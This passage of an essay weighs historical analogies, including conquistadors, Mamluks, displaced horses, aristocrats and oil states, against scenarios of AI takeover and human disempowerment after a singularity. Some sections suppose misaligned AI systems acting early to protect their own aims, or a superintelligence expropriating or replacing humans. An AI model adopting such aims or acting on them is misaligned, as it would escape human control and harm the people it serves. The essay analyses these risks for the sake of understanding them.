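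The immigrant comparison reverses the balance of power in a forecast of takeover, because human immigrants are usually weaker than the state they enter, which can refuse or deport them. The comparison also conflates two dangers. AI systems might stay loyal to a foreign company and increase its power, or they might have aims of their own, in which case the company may lose control along with everyone else. A law against foreign ownership would help only with the first.

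Harari's other example at Davos fits a loss of control better. Vortigern, a fifth-century British king, invited Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies, and they stayed and took over the country. The earliest account dates from several generations later, and DNA from burials points to large-scale migration rather than a coup by a few soldiers. But in this story, unlike in the conquest of Mexico, the newcomers arrive by invitation, do useful work and get their weapons from an employer.

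Medieval Egypt provides a better-documented case. Its sultans bought enslaved boys, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers, known as Mamluks, to create an army loyal only to its master. In 1250, after the death of the sultan who had bought many of them, a group of Mamluks murdered his son and heir, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. Their masters had shaped them from boyhood and still lost control, although the boys, being human, had ambitions that did not come from their training.

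### Newcomers made at home

Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed, and he relied on interpreters, above all a Nahua woman named Malintzin. AI developers train their systems on human records, so the systems start with our languages and detailed information about our institutions. This could make cooperation easier than it was in 1519. It could also help a hostile system, which would have information about people's habits and quarrels before people learned anything about its aims.

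AI developers make the newcomers themselves, an advantage the Aztecs did not have with the Spaniards, nor apes with humans. The history of conquest therefore provides no evidence of how much this advantage helps.

People's own incentives determine how soon advanced AI arrives and how safe it is, whereas the newcomers in a first contact story come whatever people do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at almost any task. Each company divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the risk of disaster if one succeeds. If the market is large enough, the companies race even though the expected value of winning is negative.

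*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* acknowledges that its comparison assumes that alignment has failed, that several AI systems are competing, and that some of them foresee becoming weaker relative to the others. A system that expected a newer model to overtake it might act early, even with a poor chance of success, much as Cortés gambled when he faced arrest. It would do so only if it had aims it wanted to protect.

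### The bandit and the autocrat

Some conquerors robbed and left, while others stayed and collected taxes. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks which a hostile superintelligence would do. His superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. It buys the zinc as long as governments can punish theft at an acceptable cost. Thompson then assumes that nobody can punish it, and finds three other restraints on its behaviour.

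One is rivals to flee to. Suppose that several superintelligences each control an area and people can move some of their production between areas. The local one can steal everything and earn S now, but people then leave and it earns only a small amount, s, in each later period. Or it can skim a moderate amount, T, every period. If δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much it values income one period later compared with income now, it skims when

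δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, T = 60 and s = 20, skimming gives it 40 less now and 40 more in every later period, so it skims if δ is at least 0.5.

If people have nowhere to go, the superintelligence has a stake in what they produce in future. People who lose everything stop producing more than they need, so its income from theft falls as before, and the same formula applies. Thompson takes this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit with a monopoly on theft does better by ruling as an autocrat and collecting taxes. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because a digital mind has no natural lifespan.

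The third restraint, trade on credit, applies to a superintelligence that will meet people only once. If people produce just enough to live on, there is little to steal. A superintelligence that wants more has to pay in advance for goods that don't exist yet, which it will do if it values them enough to wait. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

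Colonial history supports the first restraint. Native nations in the Great Lakes region got better terms while France and Britain competed for their trade and military help. These nations lost much of this bargaining power after France gave up its claims in 1763. But rivals can also agree to divide a territory between them, as European powers did in Africa. Thompson accepts that collusion would leave people trapped.

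The record is worse for the other two. Spanish colonists on Hispaniola depended on the labour of the native Taíno, but overwork, hunger and disease had killed nearly all of them by the 1540s. The colonists were closer to Thompson's impatient thief than to his autocrat, since many hoped to get rich and go home, and they could replace the Taíno with enslaved people from elsewhere. British colonial governments in Africa seldom paid subsistence farmers in advance to grow more. Instead, they imposed cash taxes, which forced many farmers to work for wages. In Thompson's model of credit, the superintelligence can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but not force them to work. He considers enslavement separately, and argues that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education when this raised output.

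All three restraints also depend on people producing something the superintelligence wants. Thompson expects them to because of comparative advantage. Whoever gives up the least other output by doing a task has the comparative advantage in it. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc but prefer to leave the mining to them and use its computing power on harder problems. This arrangement lasts only while the superintelligence can't cheaply build more machines to do the mining.

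If a superintelligence can replace people with machines, its patience may no longer protect them. Suppose that taxing people brings in 60 a year, that machines using the same land and energy would bring in 70, and that removing the people would cost 200 once. The extra 10 a year would pay back that cost in 20 years. A sufficiently patient superintelligence would therefore replace the people, while an impatient one would keep them and tax them.

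Thompson also considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm. But if it has no use for what people produce, they would have to pay with something else, such as land or legal rights that it couldn't simply take.

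## Horses and engines: people as labour

Thompson's superintelligence would replace people with machines if the extra income covered the cost of removing the people. Farmers in the United States made a similar calculation about horses and mules, and went from having about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. The horse analogy compares human workers with these animals, and AI systems with the tractors, cars and lorries that took over their work. In this analogy, employers replace workers because they compare costs, and the machines need not be hostile or conquer anyone.

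### From Leontief to Jones

The analogy comes from Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics. Writers disagree about when he first compared workers with horses. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), date the comparison to 1983. Others cite his 1982 article in Scientific American, and tim h, an economist who posts on the forum LessWrong, gives 1966. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *The race between machines and humans*, go back to 1952, but the words they quote from that year don't mention horses. *More than programming?* (2023) describes Leontief's 1952 article as somewhat optimistic that shorter working weeks and changes in income distribution would let the economy adapt.

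The comparison between workers and horses was in print by 1979, in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979), an article based on Leontief's testimony to Congress that year. The date to use is 1979 unless an earlier text making the comparison is found.

In that article, he used horses to show that rising labour productivity, which is output divided by the number of workers, doesn't prove that employers still need the workers. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain with ten horses, then buys tractors and harvests the same amount with one horse. Output per horse has risen from 100 tonnes to 1,000, even though the last horse is about to become unnecessary.

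Leontief set out the full argument in a 1983 National Academy of Engineering chapter, which Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. Steam engines replaced muscle power, but someone had to guide the machines, so demand for workers' mental abilities grew and wages rose. Computers replace mental work as well. Leontief concluded that a displaced worker has no more guarantee of finding another job than a displaced horse had. Lower wages could delay the change, just as smaller rations of oats could delay the purchase of a tractor, but only for a while, because tractors keep improving and a horse needs a minimum amount of food.

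His prediction about jobs has not come true so far. US unemployment was above 10 per cent when the Scientific American article appeared, and he thought each business cycle was leaving it higher than the last. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) points out that the rate has since stayed at 5.5 per cent or less for several long periods. It gives him more credit for predicting that the gains from technology would go much more to some people than to others.

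Andy Jones's *Horses*, a five-minute talk from the summer of 2025 that he posted online that December, uses the analogy to argue that steadily improving machines can match human labour suddenly. Jones, one of the first researchers at the AI company Anthropic, says that engines improved by about 20 per cent a decade for two centuries. He says this had no effect on horses for the first 120 years, and that 90 per cent of US horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

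Jones sees the same pattern in chess and in his own job. In 2024 he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. Anthropic's AI system, Claude, began answering some of them that December, and within six months Jones was getting 80 per cent fewer questions. He hopes people will get the two decades that horses had, but expects much less time.

### How many horses, and how fast they went

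Jones's dates are wrong, and the correct ones give horses about twice as long. Approximate official counts for US farms are as follows.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms | Fall since 1920 |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 21 million | |
| 1920 | 25 million | |
| 1930 | 19 million | 24 per cent |
| 1950 | 8 million | 68 per cent |
| 1960 | 3 million | 88 per cent |

The number of horses fell by a little under 60 per cent between 1930 and 1950. Other accounts put the fall from the peak to 1950 at 70 per cent, which fits the table. Jones's figure of a 90 per cent fall between 1930 and 1950 can't also be right, because there would then have been three times as many horses in 1930 as at the peak. A fall of about 90 per cent took forty years, from 1920 to 1960.

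Much of the remaining confusion comes from what each writer counts. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) gives a peak of 27.3 million "horses" in 1920, which appears to include mules and about 2 million animals in towns. Jones's 25 million matches the count for farms. Revs Institute's *Been There, Done That* puts the peak at 26 million working horses in 1910. Brynjolfsson and McAfee compare 21 million "horses and mules" in 1900 with 3 million "horses" in 1960, but the later figure also includes mules.

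The chess example also gives too short a timescale. Jones says computers gained 50 Elo rating points a year, and that in ten years a grandmaster went from winning 90 per cent of games against them to losing 90 per cent. A 90 per cent score corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, so the reversal requires a swing of about 760 points, which would take about 15 years at that rate.

These corrections don't refute Jones's main point. Employers can ignore a steadily improving machine for a long time, then switch to it much more quickly once it becomes the cheaper option. But the history of horses doesn't show that the switch has to be sudden, since farmers took decades to replace their horses even after tractors became practical.

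### Why railways brought more work for horses

Earlier inventions had also replaced horses in particular jobs without reducing the number at work. A horse towing a canal boat can move about 50 times as much as one pulling a cart, so some people in eighteenth-century England expected canals to put horses out of work. But canals made transport cheaper, so people sent far more goods.

Railways competed directly with horses. Early in 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. But trains could carry goods only as far as the station. The American Museum of Natural History's *In The City* describes how horses carted freight from trains and steamships through crowded streets to warehouses, markets and homes. The number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Horses also pulled trams, and by 1890 New Yorkers were taking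 an average of 297 horse-tram rides each a year (Access, 2007).

The railway replaced horses in one task and created more work for them in related tasks. This could continue only while there were related tasks that engines couldn't do. Early petrol tractors were huge and could plough but not work between rows of growing crops. The Farmall tractor of 1924 could do both, and later models had rubber tyres for hauling loads along roads. In 1940, most US farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 per cent had a tractor and no horses or mules. But by then there was hardly any farm work left that only a horse could do.

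Economists who doubt the horse analogy often point out that people have more jobs after two centuries of machinery. *More than programming?* reports that the United States has added over 70 million jobs since 1964. But someone in 1900 could have said much the same about horses, and the effects of partial substitutes don't show what a general substitute would do. A writer who predicts the horse's fate for people still has to show that AI will be a general substitute for them, and the history of horses is no evidence of that.

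Growth in demand helps workers only if they do some of the extra work, as Jones's own figures illustrate. Claude was soon answering 30,000 questions a month, over seven times as many as the staff had answered before. As with the canals, demand grew sharply once the service became cheap. But canal boats still needed horses to pull them, whereas Claude answered the extra questions itself.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of hay

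A common reply is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, even if machines are better at everything, but horses had one too. Suppose a horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. The horse therefore has the comparative advantage in ploughing.

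Now suppose a farmer has one of each, needs to plough 3 acres a day, and can sell any spare hauling.

| Arrangement | Ploughing | Hauling left to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor ploughs, horse hauls | 3 acres by tractor | 20 + 5 = 25 ton-miles |
| Horse ploughs what it can | 1 acre by horse, 2 by tractor | 30 ton-miles |
| No horse | 3 acres by tractor | 20 ton-miles |

The farmer does best by using the horse to plough, as the theory predicts. This frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles a day than it could without the horse. If customers pay 15 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in $1.50 a day. Its upkeep costs $1 a day, so the farmer keeps it.

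As more farmers buy tractors and lorries, the price of hauling falls. At 8 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns only 80 cents, which is less than it costs. It still has its comparative advantage, because the horse and the machine can each plough and haul as much as before. Comparative advantage determines which job a worker should do if someone employs them, but not whether the job pays enough to keep them alive.

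The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below 2 million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that it was too low to pay for the horse's feed (passage reproduced in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, The Geography of Transport Systems).

The cost of upkeep can also fall. If the horse in the example cost only 70 cents a day, the farmer would keep it even at the lower price. The price of hay in the United States fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. But a horse also needed a stable, shoes, a vet and hours of the farmer's time, and tractors reduced these costs much less.

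AI could likewise make many of the things people need cheaper. Whether it would lower their overall cost of living depends on what the machines use. Access cites estimates that a city horse ate 1.4 tons of oats and 2.4 tons of hay a year, which took five acres that could have fed six to eight people. Tractors ran on fuel, so they didn't compete with the remaining horses for that land. Data centres and automated factories need electricity and land, which people need too. If an acre or kilowatt-hour could earn more when used by machines than by people, the machines would raise people's living costs as well as lower their wages.

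### Whether people can adapt as horses could not

In *What About The Horses?*, the economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) gives three reasons why he thinks human labour will keep its value. One is that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. Two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. To meet that standard, an AI system that does the work of ten software engineers would also have to be able to do the work of ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Even people with and without a college education aren't perfect substitutes. Economists measure how readily employers swap one kind of worker for another by the elasticity of substitution. Tabarrok puts it at just under 2 for these two groups, whereas it is infinite for perfect substitutes.

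He says that engines were about 100 times better than horses at everything, which made them close to perfect substitutes. The history of the tractor counts against this, because for years tractors were good at ploughing but useless between rows of growing crops. The tractor in the worked example isn't a perfect substitute either, since it replaces five horses at the plough and ten on the road, yet it still displaces the horse. Imperfect substitution can delay replacement, but it isn't enough to prevent it.

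Tabarrok accepts that wages could fall even if people produced more. If a worker made twice as much of something and its price fell by two-thirds, the worker would earn a third less. He therefore needs his second reason, that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and equipment. Farmers still earn good money although food has become cheap, because a farmer with a tractor produces so much more.

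An important difference between people and horses is that people can train for new occupations, and they have done so repeatedly. Horses benefited from some equipment, such as canal boats, but only when someone harnessed them to it. Tabarrok expects people to move into higher-level work again, for example by running research laboratories or companies staffed by AI. But tractors created work for farmers because tractors needed drivers, whereas a superintelligence would, by definition, be better than people at nearly all the intellectual work of running a laboratory. Tabarrok's examples therefore fit the years before a singularity better than the years after it.

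His third reason is that humans own the AI systems and will spend some of the income on things other humans make. Mechanised farming also made people richer, but they didn't spend much of the extra money on anything horses could provide.

Tabarrok also describes two scenarios in which his argument could fail. In one, fairly expensive robots with human-like abilities might replace many workers without making society much richer. In the other, people might spend most of their lives in virtual reality and most of their income on status goods that only AI can make. He considers both possible but unlikely.

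### Where the saved money goes

Albrecht asks what customers buy with the money they save when AI makes something cheaper. He uses Leontief's own method to count all the human work in a purchase. A cup of coffee includes the work of the barista, the roaster, the farmer, the lorry driver and the people who built the lorry. He takes the horse outcome to mean that nothing anyone buys contains any human work, which would require human work to collapse in every industry.

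Requiring human employment to fall to zero sets the standard too high. The number of horses never fell to zero, and millions were still on farms in 1960. People would consider the horse analogy borne out long before every human worker had lost their job.

Albrecht gives evidence that spending has shifted towards human work. Most US consumer spending in 1929 went on goods, but about two-thirds now goes on services, where workers receive a larger share of the money. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices, which suggests that people buy more services because they are richer. Today, the industries that use the most software pay workers 67 per cent of the value they add, compared with 55 per cent in the industries that use the least.

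All of this evidence, like the evidence about horses before 1900, comes from a period when machines could do only part of the work. Software may have helped workers in these industries the way railways helped cart horses. Albrecht can show that demand for human work would survive a general substitute only if people care whether a human did the work.

Some probably will. In experiments he describes, knowing that others couldn't buy the same artwork raised its value by 44 per cent if a human had made it and by 21 per cent if AI had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also think the desire for human company is the strongest reason that human work won't disappear soon. People go to a play to see other people act, and many regulars choose a bar partly for its staff.

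Horses have a similar advantage in jobs that require a horse. Americans keep roughly 7 million horses today, mostly for riding, racing and showing. Rising incomes helped pay for this, as Albrecht's argument would predict. But 7 million is only about a quarter of the 1920 total.

Albrecht then works out how small the role of human labour could become. He supposes that AI takes over 85 per cent of the economy, and that the remaining 15 per cent of spending goes on things like surgery, care of the elderly and live performance. If at least 30 per cent of the price of these things pays for human work, workers receive at least

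0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045,

or 4.5 per cent of all spending. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it is a bound only if his two numbers are right, and he assumes both of them. If 5 per cent of spending went on such things, and labour made up 10 per cent of their price, the result would be 0.5 per cent.

The 4.5 per cent also does not determine what anyone earns. Suppose workers now receive 60 per cent of all spending. If their share fell to 4.5 per cent, the economy would have to grow more than 13-fold for their total pay to stay the same (0.60 / 0.045 = 13.3). Their total pay would fall by more than 60 per cent if the economy grew 5-fold, and rise by half if it grew 20-fold. Albrecht says that a falling share is compatible with rising demand for labour, but his bound includes no estimate of growth. It also does not specify whether the money goes to most people or to a few famous performers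 and surgeons.

*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* by the economist Philip Trammell, which Albrecht summarises, argues that the human share would probably keep shrinking. AI would keep inventing new goods that compete with human services for people's money. These goods would also compete for people's time, since going to a concert would mean giving up an evening of some superior AI entertainment. People would spend more on other scarce things, such as beachfront land, and investment in machines could take a growing part of total spending. Trammell's example is the original Coca-Cola, which once had half the soft drinks market. It still has loyal customers, but competition from Diet Coke, energy drinks and many others has cut its share to below 20 per cent.

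Suppose there are ten human services, and people spend ten times as much on each as on any one AI product. With ten AI products, the human services receive 100 out of every 110 dollars, or 91 per cent. With 990 AI products, they receive 100 out of every 1,090 dollars, or 9 per cent. Their share falls because there are more AI products to buy, even though the preference for human work is just as strong.

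Albrecht replies that new products would have to draw spending away from every kind of human work at once. In the calculation they do, because each new product takes a little spending from everything else. His stronger reply is that total spending would grow too. If it grew a hundredfold while the human share fell from 91 to 9 per cent, people would spend about ten times as much on human services as before. The dispute therefore depends on whether total spending grows faster than the human share shrinks, and we can't determine that from the history of horses or soft drinks.

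Wages also depend on how many people compete for the remaining work. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy of many tasks, which machines gradually become able to do. While enough tasks still need people, human labour is scarce and earns more than machines do. Once too few of these tasks are left, some people have to take jobs that machines can also do, and pay falls to what a machine would earn for the same work.

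In the simplest version, every task needs the same amount of work and people supply a fifth of all the work available. They then lose their advantage when fewer than a fifth of tasks need a human. If there were more machines, people would supply a smaller share of the work, so their labour would stay scarce for longer, which supports Tabarrok's point about investment. But having some jobs left for people isn't enough to keep wages high. Albrecht's examples, elderly care and live performance, could survive and still pay badly if everyone who had lost other work tried to enter them.

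### Owners, voters and breeders

Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept that human labour may become much less important in the long run. They argue that people still would not share the fate of horses, because people can own capital, vote and revolt. Shareholders could live on income from the machines that replaced workers, and voters could spread that income more widely. Their example is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays a dividend to each eligible resident. The dividend was $1,884 in 2014.

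They write that Leontief missed important differences between people and horses, but he had mentioned voting from the start. In the 1979 article he wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and vote. In 1983 he joked that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the defence budget. He seriously proposed sharing the remaining work through shorter hours and topping up wages with public payments. He used horses to show what the market would do if nobody intervened, not to predict what would happen to people.

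Ownership protects only people who own something, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 per cent of total wealth. Most people would therefore depend on their votes rather than their shares, and it is unclear whether they could keep either once nobody needed their work.

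The horse analogy also treats workers as something that other people buy, feed and breed. A horse's owner received everything it earned and decided how much to spend on it, so the lower "wage" in Clark's passage was a loss to the owner. Horses also didn't buy anything, so replacing them took away no customers. Workers spend what they earn, and if they lost their wages, the savings Albrecht describes would belong mostly to the owners of machines. Demand for human services would then depend on what those owners wanted.

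The population figures depend on this assumption more than on any other. Horse numbers fell mainly because owners stopped breeding replacements. If a horse works for about 20 years, a farmer who buys no new ones loses about 5 per cent of his horses a year, which is close to the average rate of decline between 1920 and 1960. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that many farmers kept their old horses after buying machines. In 1940 only about 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from US farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, and the share was less than half even at its later peak.

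Employers don't decide how many people are born. If a company stops employing people, they and any children they have will still need food and housing. Poverty might lead people to have fewer children, but that would be their own decision. A fall in demand for human labour would therefore first lower people's pay or make them more dependent on others, and the 88 per cent fall in the number of horses can't be used to predict what would happen to the number of people.

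The analogy also includes a farmer, who owns both the horse and the tractor and chooses between them. The tractor has no aims and makes no decisions. If AI systems correspond to tractors, the farmer has to be a person or a company, so humans are both the workers who lose their place and the owners who replace them. On this reading, the machines stay under human control and the conflict is between people. Leontief's remedies suit that conflict because a government can tax the owners.

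After a singularity in Vinge's sense, a superintelligence might be the one choosing between human workers and machines it had built, as farmers chose between horses and tractors. Public payments and shorter hours would then help people only if the superintelligence obeyed human laws.

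## Aristocrats, pensioners and oil states: people who live without being needed

Pensioners, landed aristocrats and the citizens of some oil states can live comfortably although nobody needs their work, because their income depends on law rather than labour. Writers compare them with humanity after a singularity, when machines would do the work and people would live on dividends, rents or public payments, even if their wages no longer covered the cost of living. How long this could last depends on why those who run the economy would keep paying.

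### Humanity in retirement

Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, imagines an economy run by "ems", which are computer models made from scans of particular people's brains. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human. Trillions of ems soon live in a few dense cities, while humans own most of the rest of the Earth and live on their investments in the em economy. Hanson thinks ems might leave them in peace, since "we rarely kill our retirees and take their stuff".

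The argument can be set out as follows:

1. Humans own nearly all the assets at the start.
2. The law that protects property survives the change.
3. Those who run the economy gain more by respecting that law than by breaking it.
4. Therefore humans can live on what they own.

The conclusion also depends on each person owning enough to live on. Hanson warns that once robots do nearly all the work, people without assets, insurance or charity could starve.

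### Who would own the machines

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel examine the first premise. Production currently requires both machines and workers. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so each extra piece of capital earns less than the last, while workers' pay rises. Trammell and Patel argue that this will stop once robots can do all the work. Nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital.

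About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent hold no shares. In 2023 the richest 1 per cent of households owned 54 per cent of the public shares held by households, and the poorer half owned 1 per cent. If all income came from shares divided in this way, people in the poorer half would receive a fiftieth of the average income. The economy would have to grow 50-fold before they received as much as the average person does today. Owning a modest house would not help much, because a house is not used to produce computers, robots or energy.

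*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an argument that people might keep the shares of wealth they started with, because everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same return. Trammell and Patel instead expect the wealth gap to widen, because the rich save more and can buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. Private firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today.

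Their remedy is a steep tax on capital, which would need international agreement. If investments returned 100 per cent a year, an investor who put all new money into a low-tax country would have most of their capital there within a year.

Mechanize's *Life after work* is more optimistic. Like Brynjolfsson and McAfee, the company expects income from property and public payments to make up for lower wages. Mechanize works on automating labour, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital* that the debate about shares assumes humans would keep the capital at all, which nobody has shown.

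### Why workers leave pensioners alone

Hanson once gave a talk on this subject to about 70 retired people. He reports in *Retiring Humans* that many of them thought only empathy stops other people from killing them and taking their property. He believes there are also economic reasons. If ems and humans used the same courts, banks and markets, an attack on human property might make ems' own property less secure.

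This reason is weaker than it sounds, because a state can rob one group and still protect everyone else. In the 1930s the German government took businesses, homes and savings from Jewish citizens while its courts enforced contracts between other Germans. A commenter on Hanson's post similarly argues that robots could easily agree to single out humans.

Workers also have reasons to protect pensioners that machines might not share. Most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Many pensioners live largely on public pensions rather than investments, and they vote. Hanson's ems would share one of these motives because they also retire, living a life of leisure at a slower speed. He expects retired ems to be allies of humans. An AI system not copied from a person might not expect to retire.

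Pensioners can also lose the value of their savings without anyone taking their property. Prices in Russia rose about 26-fold in 1992, so money that would have paid for years of retirement soon bought very little.

The speed of the ems adds a further risk, because many of their generations pass in one human year. In an exchange with Hanson on Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, and calculates a risk of around 40 per cent per human year. That figure requires about 100 em generations a year (1 − 0.995^100 = 0.39). At Hanson's typical speed, a human year would contain 40 generations of 25 years each, and the risk would be 18 per cent a year, or about 87 per cent over ten years.

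Caplan's calculation assumes the risk never falls, but a rule that has lasted many generations may be safer than a new one. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees. He expects the em era to last only a year or two and says little about what would follow.

### What happened to the landowners

Aristocrats are a closer match for future humans than pensioners, because they owned most of the wealth and controlled the government when a new kind of economy arrived. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that aristocrats still lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. Factories replaced land as the most profitable form of capital, and most of the growth went to new firms. Industrialists also knew far more about those businesses than landowners did. Human owners would have the same difficulties with firms run by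 AI.

Millidge adds that owners' share of the economy shrinks unless they capture all the gains from growth. If 1 per cent of the total passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves after 69 rounds. The owners could still be extremely rich, because the economy would be so much larger. He expects most people to live better than they do now but to lose control of the economy.

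The British case fits his conclusion better than his explanation. In the 1870s, about 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of the very rich until about 1880, roughly a century after factories began to spread. Many landowners profited from industry because they owned the coal under their fields or the ground on which towns were built.

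The British aristocracy began to decline when railways and steamships brought cheap grain from America. The price of wheat fell by about half between the early 1870s and the mid-1890s, and farm rents in England fell by about a quarter. France and Germany put tariffs on imported grain. British governments did not, partly because industrial workers wanted cheap bread and many of them had recently gained the vote. Parliament then raised the top rate of tax on inherited estates from 8 per cent in 1894 to 40 per cent in 1919 and 80 per cent in 1949. The House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911.

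On the forum LessWrong, commenters on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disagreed about how badly the aristocrats had done. One wrote that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average. Another replied that people notice the royal families that survived and forget the others. There is evidence for both views. The campaigner Guy Shrubsole estimated in 2019 that the aristocracy and gentry still own about 30 per cent of England, but Russia's landlords lost their estates without compensation in 1917.

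British landowners kept as much property as they did because manufacturers, shopkeepers and savers, whom the economy needed, relied on the same property law and did not want to weaken it. Newly rich families also wanted to join the aristocracy. When the American railway heiress Consuelo Vanderbilt married the Duke of Marlborough in 1895, he received about $2.5 million in railway shares. AI systems might rely on the same property law as humans, but they would have no obvious reason to want a title or a marriage.

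Another commenter on LessWrong argued that people would keep most of their capital if alignment succeeded. It would be as if aristocrats who owned a given share of the capital also had that share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. No real aristocracy had servants this loyal, so the decline of aristocracies can't show what would happen to owners who did.

Without such loyalty, people might receive income from property they have little control over. Caplan thinks humans in Hanson's world would be "ultimately in charge", like shareholders who employ others to assemble cars. Millidge thinks shareholders have little control even today, because managers know more about the company and have more reason to pay attention to it. If he is right, people could lose control of the economy long before they lost ownership of it.

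### States that do not need their people

Shareholders and pensioners both rely on governments to enforce their claims. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens largely because they have needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders. If AI took over these roles, citizens would lose influence without any AI system rebelling. Elections might continue but have less effect on what governments do.

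Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because machines outbid them for land and energy. Public payments might prevent this poverty, but people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Workers had an advantage over horses because they could vote, but on this account votes could also lose their influence.

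*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares income from AI with income from oil. Rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxes, often do less for ordinary citizens than states with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. A government that lived on AI would likewise gain little by educating its people. In the best case Drago and Laine describe, society would resemble a richer, more unequal Norway where almost nobody could change their position.

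Norwegians still have to do most of their country's work and pay most of its taxes, so Norway does not test whether people can live well without being needed. Its oil fund was worth about 19.7 trillion kroner at the end of 2024, or about 3.5 million per resident. The government aims to spend about 3 per cent of the fund a year, which is 105,000 kroner a person, roughly a seventh of average full-time pay. Norway also adopted universal suffrage in 1913, more than fifty years before the discovery of oil.

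Equatorial Guinea was already a dictatorship when companies found large oil reserves there in the 1990s. By 2008 its output per head was higher than Poland's. But more than three-quarters of its people were below the national poverty line in 2006, according to a household survey. Human Rights Watch reported that the government spent only 2 to 3 per cent of its budget on health and education in 2008 and 2011.

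This contrast supports Drago and Laine only in part, because each country largely kept the kind of government it had before the oil. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed many countries over time and found in 2011 that resource wealth did not generally make them more authoritarian. Other researchers dispute this finding for the years since the 1970s.

Qatar is a better test of whether a government will look after people it doesn't need. Foreigners do most of the work and citizens pay no income tax, yet the ruling family provides citizens with free schooling, healthcare and well-paid public jobs. The state clearly needs its migrant workers more, but until 2020 most of them could not change jobs without their employer's permission. A government may therefore treat people it doesn't need better than those it depends on.

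Fear of unrest may explain some of this generosity. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in extra spending, and Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars. To put down a revolt, the Gulf's rulers still need soldiers and police officers who will obey them. AI systems might be able to do that work instead, so a state that got its income from AI could have less to fear from its people than any oil state has had.

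### Power without work

Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive even if the economy did not need human labour. They argue that people can have power because they are "necessary for production" or "sufficient for destruction". The ability to cause serious damage might remain widespread, and they hope that society could turn some of that ability into a lawful say in how resources are used. They compare this with how people who stopped doing physical work could go to the gym to stay fit.

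In a comment below the essay, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that a biological weapon mostly threatens humans, and that a state run by machines would have much less to fear from one. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason to keep fewer people or to confine them. This is a serious objection to relying on violence, but people have also gained power through strikes and votes. The objection leaves open whether people could secure lasting rights while the state still needed them.

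They would have time to try only if the change were slow enough or something interrupted it. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that in these scenarios people lose influence gradually while AI progresses without interruption. A financial crash or a visible disaster might lead voters to change course while employers and armies still depended on them.

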